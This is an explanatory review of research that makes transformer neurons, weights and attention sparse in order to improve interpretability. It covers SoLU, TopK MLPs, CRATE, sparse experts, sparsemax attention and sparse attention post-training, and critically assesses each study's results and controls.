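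To test the idea, the researchers trained ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 neurons from each model and shuffled them so that the evaluators, who were members of the team, didn't know which model a neuron came from. An evaluator spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 text snippets with the strong activations highlighted. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

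In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%, but in the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the 64-layer increase is about five neurons, or one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 25-point increase in the smaller models is nearly three standard errors in a single model, and it appeared at four sizes.

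Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. But if size alone made neurons harder to recognise, the ordinary 64-layer model should have scored worse than the smaller ordinary models, and it scored about as well.

The SoLU models made some neurons much easier to find. One fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Another fires only on numbers used to count people. Three others fire on the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Many of the newly understandable neurons were in early layers, where the team had made almost no progress interpreting neurons in ordinary models.

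### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU suppresses

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation. With it, the SoLU models matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and two features of equal strength, one on a single neuron and the other spread over four. The table shows what happens to each feature when it is active alone.

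| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4, then seven zeros | 2, 2, 2, 2, then four zeros |
| Length of the input vector | 4 | 4 |
| After SoLU | 3.5, then seven zeros | 0.44 four times, then four zeros |
| Length after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| After LayerNorm | 2.6, then −0.4 seven times | 1 four times, then −1 four times |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2.8 | 2.8 |

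SoLU shrinks the spread feature to a quarter of the other feature's length, and LayerNorm then makes their lengths equal again. The evaluators looked at the activations between these two steps, where the spread feature is weak, but the rest of the model receives it at full strength after LayerNorm.

If both features are active at once, SoLU suppresses the spread feature relative to the one on a single neuron. With inputs of (4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), the first value is twice as large as each of the next four before SoLU and about 15 times as large afterwards. LayerNorm rescales all the values together, so the imbalance remains. A spread feature therefore affects the output mostly when no single-neuron feature is active.

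The algebra makes the problem plainer. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the values share:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

A model with the activation function $x\,e^x$ would therefore give exactly the same outputs, so the softmax denominator changes only the activations that people inspect.

Elhage and colleagues also looked for the hidden features directly by comparing text examples at different activation strengths before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more of the examples after LayerNorm didn't fit the description, especially where the activation was weak. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" and found the same pattern. Although the researcher knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and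 which from after, and the count covers only one neuron, the result matches the arithmetic.

Another control, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from LayerNorm, but a sample of 60 neurons is too small to tell how much.

The team later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test. A neuron's strongest activations show whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly, but they are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour in a design like SoLU, which favours clean strong activations. Although the rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations cleaner, it is therefore weak evidence that the neurons are monosemantic.

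### The TopK transformer

TopK keeps only the K strongest activations. It sets the rest to exactly zero, so no later step can amplify them. *Sparse Transformer* uses TopK in every MLP of its five-layer models, which were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The paper trains 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). All 35 started from the same random seed and saw the data in the same order.

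A simple formula fits the final losses well, explaining 94% of their variance:

$$L(M, K) = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. According to the formula, a model that goes from 64 active neurons to 8 can keep the same loss if it is made about 2.3 times as wide. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models could tolerate strong sparsity.

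However, the main TopK model, with K = 8, needs 8,192 neurons per layer to reach the same loss as an ordinary dense model with 1,024, so its MLP has to be eight times as wide. Only eight neurons contribute to each output, but the model has to compute all 8,192 to find the eight largest. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer, compared with about 0.5 million for the whole dense MLP.

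For the interpretability test, the researchers sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron based on the examples that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
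| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the TopK model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the TopK model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| TopK, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The TopK model scores 0.26 higher than the dense model with the same loss. Width can explain only a small part of that gap, because the TopK model also scores 0.20 higher than the equally wide dense model. The TopK model has a higher loss than that wide dense model, but this is unlikely to explain its higher score, because the narrowest dense model has the highest loss of the three dense models and the lowest score.

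It is less clear whether TopK changed what the neurons respond to or mainly removed their weak activations. The test sampled active examples in proportion to their strength, so some of the dense models' examples were still weak, and weak activations are often the hardest to describe. TopK removes most of these. Rescoring the dense neurons while counting only the eight largest activations on each token as active would show how much of the gap this explains. Even if this explained a lot, the TopK model would still have the advantage of running without the weak activations.

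The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires on planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", and another on loud noises. Active neurons still vary in how strongly they fire. A neuron for the moral at the end of a story reaches 0.25 on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson", about 0.12 on the same word in other stories, and 0.02 on "that" in "learned that". A neuron in the next layer peaks at 0.31 on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. It also fires at about 0.03 on words like "it" and "in", which are much more loosely related to surprises. Even with K = 8, a short label fits the strong activations better than the weak ones. The paper doesn't test replacing every surviving value with a fixed one, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on these differences.

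### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main TopK model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Keeping only 11 neurons and setting the rest to zero preserves about 95% of that probability, while setting just those 11 to zero cuts it to a fifth. Some of the 11 fire on words such as "for" and "something", others fire on the character's hunger, and others promote "eat" directly.

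When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "point" became more likely. This confirms which words the neuron promotes. But a ReLU neuron's activation can never be negative, so the experiment shows little about how the neuron's ordinary variation affects the model.

The researchers searched for circuits on 16 prompts. On 15 of them, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer could reproduce 95% of the original probability. These circuits had between 3 and 49 neurons, with a median of 12. Removing a circuit had less consistent effects. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons reproduce 96% of the probability, but the model keeps about 91% of it without them, so other neurons must be able to support the same prediction. With circuits of 20 neurons, removal cut the probability to a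 fifth or less on 11 of the 16 prompts.

The search chose its twelve neurons from a small fraction of the model's 40,960. With K = 8 and five layers, at most 40 neurons are active on any one token, so a ten-token prompt activates at most 400, and only those are candidates. This makes the small number less surprising, and it also weakens one of the controls. Removing 11 random neurons barely changed the prediction of "eat", but a random set of 11 would usually contain no active neurons.

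The paper's circuits are small enough for a person to read, which is useful in itself. But the paper gives no circuit sizes for the dense models in the same grid, so the effect of TopK training on circuit size is unknown.

### Checking sparse coders against known neurons

Each MLP output in the TopK model is a sum of at most eight known vectors, so a sparse coder's features can be checked against them. Ordinary models don't allow this check because their correct features are unknown. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and K = 8, to see whether they would recover the known vectors. For each neuron, they found the learned output direction most similar to the neuron's own, then averaged the cosine similarities.

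The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. Chance would give about 0.24, the similarity of the best match among 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The transcoder thus covered about 60% of the distance from chance to a perfect match, and the autoencoder about 30%.

The autoencoder's result is striking because the conditions were ideal for it. The layer's outputs were sparse sums of 8,192 fixed vectors, and the autoencoder had 8,192 features. It reconstructed the outputs well, with a normalised squared error of 0.038 (the transcoder's was 0.010). Accurate reconstruction with a few active features therefore doesn't guarantee that those features are the units the model uses.

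The transcoder may have had an unfair advantage, since it has almost the same form as the layer it was copying. The researchers checked this by changing K to 4 and 16 and trying two other sparsity rules. The transcoder did better every time, across three training runs per setting.

### Compressing sparse neurons into polysemantic ones

The researchers used the same layer to test superposition with features that a model had learned from text. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the TopK layer's 8,192 neurons. They then measured each dense neuron's average activation when a given sparse neuron fired.

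For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of that activity. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. The four sparse neurons that contributed most to one dense neuron had nothing obvious in common. One helped predict body parts after "own", another verbs after "they", a third "again" or "in" after "together", and the fourth time expressions after "upon".

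The contrast between 20 and 150 follows largely from the widths of the two layers, although the researchers call it the expected signature of superposition. If each of 8,192 sparse neurons is linked to 20 of the 1,024 dense ones, each dense neuron must have an average of 160 links. The figure of 20 is more informative, because if activity were spread evenly over the dense layer, it would take about 820 neurons to account for 80% of it. As further evidence, a dense neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the corresponding mixture of sparse neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

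This experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer into a narrower one produces polysemantic neurons that systematically mix the sparse layer's features. The narrower layer copied the sparse one imperfectly, with a normalised error of 0.078. The experiment doesn't establish whether ordinary dense MLPs are compressed versions of some wider sparse layer, because here the sparse layer existed from the start.

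### CRATE: sparse coding inside the model

Bai and Ma redesigned more of the transformer. Their CRATE language models replace the MLP with two steps of a standard algorithm for sparse coding, which tries to rebuild the layer's input $z$ from a few columns of a learned matrix $D$:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^{\top} z - \eta\lambda)$$

$$A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_1 + \eta D^{\top}(z - D A_1) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

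The neurons' activations are $A_2$, and the layer's output is $D A_2$. The first step applies a threshold like the one an L1 penalty produces. The second step compares the reconstructed input $D A_1$ with the actual input and adjusts the activations to reduce the difference. Neurons with similar columns in $D$ therefore inhibit each other, because the part of the input that one neuron already accounts for no longer activates the others.

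Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2-style models by having a language model predict each neuron's activations from a description of the neuron. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, expressed as a percentage.

| Layers | CRATE, random passages | GPT-2 style, random passages | CRATE, strong and random passages | GPT-2 style, strong and random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
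| 1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

CRATE scores higher at every size except the smallest, where it does clearly worse. Bai and Ma emphasise that, with six layers, CRATE scores about twice as high as the ordinary model on random passages. But both scores are very low, and a correlation of 6.4% means that the descriptions barely predict when a typical neuron fires. At 12 layers, the two models also score nearly the same when the test includes strongly activating passages.

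The comparison doesn't match CRATE with an ordinary model of equal loss. With three layers, for example, CRATE's loss is 3.46 and the ordinary model's is 3.11. At the two largest sizes, CRATE also has only about two-thirds as many parameters, because it reuses the same matrix. Bai and Ma argue that weaker performance doesn't explain CRATE's higher interpretability scores, since CRATE became more interpretable as its training continued. Comparing it with an ordinary model trained to the same loss would test this more directly.

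More surprisingly, CRATE's activations are denser than those of the ordinary models. Bai and Ma explain that CRATE's activations represent the token's whole state, while a GPT-2 MLP computes only an update to it. That may be a good reason not to expect equal sparsity. But the language model had to predict these denser activations, so CRATE's higher scores can't be due to fewer active neurons. They might come from the competition between neurons, the changed attention layers or something else in the design.

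### A few neurons from a very large pool

The TopK transformer wastes computation because it evaluates every neuron and discards nearly all of them. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, avoids this by letting a small gating network choose the neurons first. The gating network computes two short lists of scores, and each neuron corresponds to one pair of entries. Two lists of 1,000 scores are thus enough to choose among a million neurons. The layer then computes only the eight chosen ones:

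$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } 8} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z)$$

Several such selections run in parallel, and the layer adds up their results. The neurons have no ReLU or GELU, so once the gates $g_i$ are fixed, the layer is a linear function of its input. Adding a ReLU made the predictions worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1 in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Schug's sparse models performed better than dense ones trained with the same amount of computation, although they need many more parameters.

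The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug treats a token's list of gates as a label for the layer's computation on that token, and looks for other tokens with similar gates. The gates on names resemble one another and are close to those on pronouns. The gates on "dog" resemble those on "cat", "bunny" and "kitten", while those on "wore" have no close match.

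To test whether the gates affect predictions, Schug transferred them between prompts with different nouns, such as "The turtle was", which the stories often continue with "slow". This moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's usual adjective. Transferring the gates at the noun had a larger effect than transferring them at the last word.

These experiments show that similar words use similar sets of neurons. Similar words probably also produce similar activations in a dense MLP, but Schug doesn't report running the same search on one. No one tried to describe the individual neurons. Each chosen neuron has two graded values to explain, its gate and the product $w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z$, which can be positive or negative.

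A mixture-of-experts layer also saves computation, by choosing neurons in groups. It is equivalent to one wide MLP in which every neuron outside the chosen experts is zero. If a layer has eight experts of 1,000 neurons and uses two, at least 6,000 of its 8,000 neurons are zero on any token. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) add more zeros by using ReLU inside the experts and sending tokens to the experts whose activations are expected to be sparsest. On chess and ordinary text, their models' neurons scored better for interpretability than those of dense models, with perplexity slightly better than GPT-2's. The design changes the width, the activation function and the routing together, so a comparison with GPT-2 alone can't separate their effects.

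### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Knowing which eight neurons are active in the TopK transformer doesn't explain why, because each neuron still combines 256 input values through dense weights. Gao and colleagues instead make the weights sparse by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. On simple Python tasks, the resulting models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar overall loss.

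The clearest example is a circuit with nine connections that determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The second neuron is easy to understand, but it has three states (positive, negative and inactive), so an off/on description wouldn't fit it.

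The exact size of an activation matters in a different circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head detects a nested list if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit a closing bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is unusually strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers predicted the failure before they had seen it. A description that recorded only whether the signal was on or off would not have predicted it.

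Sparse weights also made the residual stream sparser, as measured by kurtosis. But the models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points, so sparse weights alone don't explain the 16-fold reduction in circuit size. Varying this limit showed that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. With sparse weights, the models could have more active values without becoming polysemantic. The two kinds of sparsity may therefore have some of the same effects.

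When few weights remain, people can sometimes read a neuron's inputs one by one, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for their speech-verb neuron. This quickly gets harder as circuits grow. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that matter for the task. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

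These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with linear "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

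### What each comparison holds fixed

Other differences between the two models affect how much of a gain can be attributed to sparsity. In every comparison in the table, both models had the same training data.

| Design | Loss, compared with the ordinary model | Neurons per layer | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | About equal | Equal | Extra LayerNorm |
| TopK transformer and narrower dense model | Equal | 8 times as many | None |
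| TopK transformer and equally wide dense model | Higher | Equal | None |
| CRATE | Higher | Equal | New attention, shared weights, fewer parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformer | About equal | Not matched | Limit on activations, far more computation |

Only the TopK transformer has a comparison in which the sparsity rule is the only design change. TopK raises the loss at a fixed width, so a single dense model can't match it on both loss and width. Comparing it with two dense models, one matched on loss and the other on width, is a good solution. The TopK neurons score much higher than those in both dense models, so neither extra width nor a weaker model probably explains the difference. None of these designs trains neurons towards a fixed "on" value, so the improvement also can't be due to near-binary activations.

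The main uncertainty is how far the result extends. The intervals around the scores reflect the choice of 100 neurons from each model, not variation between training runs, because every model had the same seed. The models are also tiny and trained only on children's stories, where a neuron for "the moral of the story" or "loud noises" covers a fair amount of what a model needs to represent. Softmax linear units seemed to work well in models with up to 40 layers but lost most of their advantage at 64. Nobody has yet trained a TopK transformer large enough to find out whether it would also lose its advantage.

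## Experiments that make attention between tokens sparse

The TopK transformer leaves attention dense, so each head still draws on every earlier token. When GPT-2 small reads 64 tokens, its 144 heads form about 300,000 links between tokens, and none has a weight of exactly zero. Researchers have tried to remove most of these links and find out whether the remaining ones show how a model works. The most ambitious attempt takes already trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters and trains them further to make their attention sparse.

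### Heads that learn how sparse to be

An early attempt, *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replaced softmax with entmax in translation models and let each head learn its own $\alpha$, between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). On four language pairs, these models scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than softmax models on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, but trained at about three-quarters of the speed. Most heads became denser at first, and some turned sparser after about a thousand steps.

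The researchers then looked for heads with recognisable jobs and measured how much of their weight went where it should.

| Job of the head | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the previous token (median weight) | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Look from a question word to the question mark (average weight) | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Join the pieces of a split word (score of the best head) | below 80% | 85.6% | 89.8% |

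The softmax heads already do the first two jobs almost perfectly. In the model with learned $\alpha$, the head for question marks learned a value of 1.05, which is nearly softmax. So a head can put almost all its weight on one token even when nothing encourages it to be sparse. Only the third job is noticeably clearer in the sparse models. The researchers examined heads whose jobs they could recognise, so the table doesn't show whether a typical head became easier to understand.

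### Why a link may not point to an influential word

An attention link can mislead even if its weight is 1, because a head reads the state at a token's position, and earlier layers may have added information from other words to that state. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested how much this matters in small text classifiers, which were either recurrent networks or transformers with two layers and one head. In both, an encoder first mixes information from different words, and the attention under study reads the encoder's outputs.

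They used gradients to estimate how much each input word and each encoder output affected the prediction. The table shows the rank correlation between the attention weights and these estimates. IMDb and SST are sentiment tasks, and 20News is a topic task.

| Model and task | Input words, softmax | Input words, sparsemax | Encoder outputs, softmax | Encoder outputs, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
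| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Sparse attention was usually a better guide to which encoder outputs mattered, but in the transformers it was a worse guide to which input words mattered. Some of the improvement for encoder outputs is automatic, because an output with a sparsemax weight of zero also has a gradient of zero. The results for input words don't have this problem, and they count against reading sparse attention as an explanation.

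Two of the paper's other arguments are weaker. Meister and colleagues say that importance spreads over more input words as attention gets sparser, but they report negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between this spread and a setting that increases sparsity. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that importance becomes more concentrated. Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more, but their measure of mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six comparisons.

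The basic objection still holds despite these problems, because a sparse final step can't undo the mixing of information between words that has already happened. On a scale where 0 means that one word determines an encoder output and 1 means that all words matter equally, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, with or without sparse attention. Meister and colleagues also mention that Treviso and Martins (2020) found the opposite result, that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

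### SPARTAN and the counting of indirect routes

One response is to make attention sparse in every layer and track indirect routes between tokens. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) did this for models that predict how the objects in a scene will move. Each token stands for an object, and two tokens should be linked only when one object affects the other. For example, two billiard balls need a link when they are about to collide but not when they are far apart.

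Lei and colleagues argue that training ordinary attention and keeping the links with large weights is an unreliable way to find the links a model needs. A model can use an object with a small nonzero weight, and can put large weights on objects it doesn't use. SPARTAN instead gives every link a random gate of 0 or 1 and penalises open gates. Keeping an unnecessary link then adds to the penalty, while removing a necessary one makes the predictions worse.

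Penalising the links in each layer separately would miss indirect influence. Suppose object B draws on C in the first layer, and A draws on B in the second. No link joins A and C, but information about C can still reach A. For two layers, SPARTAN counts the routes with

$$\bar A = (A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I) = A^{(2)}A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(1)} + I$$

$A^{(l)}_{ij}$ is 1 if object $i$ uses information from object $j$ in layer $l$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries each object's own state forward. $\bar A_{ij}$ is the number of routes from $j$ to $i$, and the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ gives the number of two-step routes. The penalty is the total number of routes.

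Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on simulated physical environments and on traffic data. SPARTAN identified which objects influence one another more accurately than earlier models, and its predictions were more robust when the researchers removed irrelevant objects. Removing objects is close to the test needed to address Meister and colleagues' objection, because it checks whether inputs without a link have no effect. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same gates and route penalty to learn which parameters of a physical system affect which of its components.

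### Sparse post-training, step by step

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted SPARTAN to language models. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. Their method starts from a trained model and puts the on/off gate described earlier, $A_{ij}$, on each link. A head's output at token $i$ becomes

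$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A Gumbel-softmax relaxation lets gradients pass through the random choice. The gates use the queries and keys that the model already has, so the researchers can load its weights unchanged. The gates disturb the model at first, but it recovers within a few training steps.

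In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 64, so the softmax divides each score by 8 while the gate uses the full score. The table shows an example for one query in a head with three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $q \cdot k$ | 8 | 4 | −8 |
| Softmax weight | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Chance that the gate is 1 | 99.97% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Most likely final weight | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0 |

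The surviving weights stay graded because nothing in the method pushes 0.57 and 0.35 towards a common "on" value. They add up to only 0.92 because the head doesn't redistribute the closed link's weight to them.

The gates can also turn a head off. If all three scores fall by 16, all three gates almost certainly close, while the softmax weights stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores.

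A closed link can still have a small effect that an explanation based only on open links would miss, because its score remains in the softmax's denominator. For example, if token 3's score fell from −8 to −80, its gate would stay closed, but the other two weights would rise to 0.62 and 0.38.

Training minimises the expected number of open links while keeping the language-modelling loss (CE) below a ceiling $\tau$:

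$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}|A_l| = \sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The sum for layer $l$ includes all its heads. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the ceiling:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily training weighs the loss against the number of open links. Suppose closing 100 links would raise the loss by 0.001. If $\lambda$ is 50,000, that increase counts as much as 50 links, so training closes the 100 links. If $\lambda$ is 200,000, it counts as much as 200 links, so they stay open. Training raises $\lambda$ whenever the loss is above the ceiling and lowers it whenever the loss is below.

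A ceiling on loss lets researchers choose how much loss they will accept, and training then removes as many connections as it can within that limit. With a fixed penalty, they have to guess a suitable strength, and Lei and colleagues found that too strong a penalty could remove every connection. The ceiling also makes it fairer to compare the sparse and original models, because they have nearly equal loss and the same size.

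### A small model that adds

Draye and colleagues illustrate the effect with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer. They trained both from scratch, one with a fixed penalty on links. Both models get the sums right, but the model trained without the penalty spreads its attention across nearly all the positions, so its attention pattern reveals little about how it adds.

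In the sparse model, the links look like written addition. The first layer links each digit of the answer to the two digits that have to be added. The second layer links it to a carry only if there is one, so 23 + 45 needs no carry links, 27 + 45 needs one, and 67 + 45 needs two. A carry link therefore shows that the model is carrying. The evidence is a few example sums, on a task whose correct method was already known.

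### How many links remain

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small and to OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how many links remain per head, calculated from the share of remaining links for texts of the length used in training.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 64 | 512 |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss after | about 3.50 | about 2.29 |
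| Links left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Links per head | 4.6 or 9.0 | about 580 or 1,150 |
| Links per head and token | 0.07 or 0.14 | 1.1 or 2.3 |

The last rows give two numbers because there are two ways to count the possible links. A head can't look at later tokens, so a 64-token text has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 possible links per head, and 0.22% of these is 4.6. If the total instead includes all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, 0.22% is 9.0. Either way, the average GPT-2 head is completely off at at least six out of seven tokens.

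The average OLMo head has at least one link per token. It keeps twice the share of links that GPT-2 does, and its texts are eight times as long, so it has about 16 times as many links per token. In long texts, even a small percentage can leave many links to explain. In a preliminary test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of links remained, which is 16 or 33 per head and token. That model found hidden facts in long texts about as well as a dense version did (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, and 92.2% against 92.5% on another).

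The increases in loss correspond to perplexity about 2% higher for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. Sparsity itself may raise loss by more than this, because the sparse models also had extra training, which could have offset some of the increase. Training the original models without gates, for equally long on the same data, would show how much. The extra training took one week on a single GPU for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo, which is little compute compared with training Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models.

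Draye and colleagues also tried to make the original models sparse without training, by keeping only the few largest weights in each head. The loss rose significantly, so the small weights had helped the original models make predictions. A model trained under this limit would be a fairer comparison.

### Smaller circuits

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. In one task, the model had to complete "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John". In another, it was given the start of a range of years, 1363, and had to complete the range with a later year. OLMo also had to continue the documentation of a Python function with the right argument name. They ranked the components by their effect and counted how many they had to keep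 to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

The clearest result is on copying repeated text, which took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The sparse models also tended to have smaller circuits than the original models when the researchers ranked components once for a whole task instead of separately for each prompt.

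The drop in links is less impressive than it looks, because a circuit can't include a closed link and the sparse models have roughly 230 to 450 times fewer open links to begin with. The drop in heads is much smaller, but it is better evidence that computation has become more concentrated. Even this drop is partly a direct result of the penalty, since some heads in the sparse models are almost always off.

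In the first version of the paper, the researchers set the sparse model's excluded heads to zero but fixed the original model's at their average activation. Using the average usually disturbs a model less than using zero, so this choice probably favoured the original model and doesn't explain why its circuits are larger.

Draye and colleagues claim better interpretability only for circuits. A smaller circuit has fewer parts, but each part may still be hard to understand. The SoLU and TopK experiments compared how well people or language models could describe individual neurons, but Draye and colleagues didn't make a similar comparison for individual attention heads before and after the training.

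### Tracing features through attention

Sparse attention may be most useful in attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues built these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. A feature at one token can influence a feature at another only through attention, and in a dense model a single edge can combine the effects of many heads and many pairs of tokens. Each edge involved 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in the sparse model than in the dense one.

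This helps with a weakness of these graphs. Barez and colleagues explain that the standard method holds the attention pattern fixed, so a graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended to those tokens. If only a few heads carry an influence, researchers can examine each one's queries and keys.

Draye and colleagues did this for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "'. After pruning, the graph has 82 features, most of them in groups that the researchers named after opposites, large size, brackets and the final answer. A few heads carry information to the end of the prompt, almost all of it from the word "large". The features that make one of these heads attend to "large" respond to large quantities and to contrast. The researchers conclude that these heads carry the information the model needs to turn "large" into "small".

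The features don't fit this account neatly. One in the "opposite" group fires on "wider", as in "the wider region", and one in the "large" group fires on "full". The examples for the "brackets" group are mostly words inside quotation marks. Sparse attention makes the routes between features easier to follow without making the features themselves clearer. The detailed account also covers only one prompt.

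### Whether the sparse model explains the original

Draye and colleagues compared the sparse GPT-2 with the original and found that 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same on two tasks. Whether this is more than chance depends on how many heads they compared, because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 20 from GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 14% of their heads on average, and two random sets of 60 would share about 42%.

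Individual links overlap much less. The researchers compared each sparse head's links with the same number of the strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only 5% to 10% were the same, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. The sparse model therefore does the same tasks but is largely reorganised, so an explanation of it can't simply be carried over to the original.

Barez, Draye and colleagues suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. If the training had removed only noise, most of the remaining links should have been among the strongest in the original model. The low overlap fits better with a model that can do the same work in several ways, one of which needs far fewer links.

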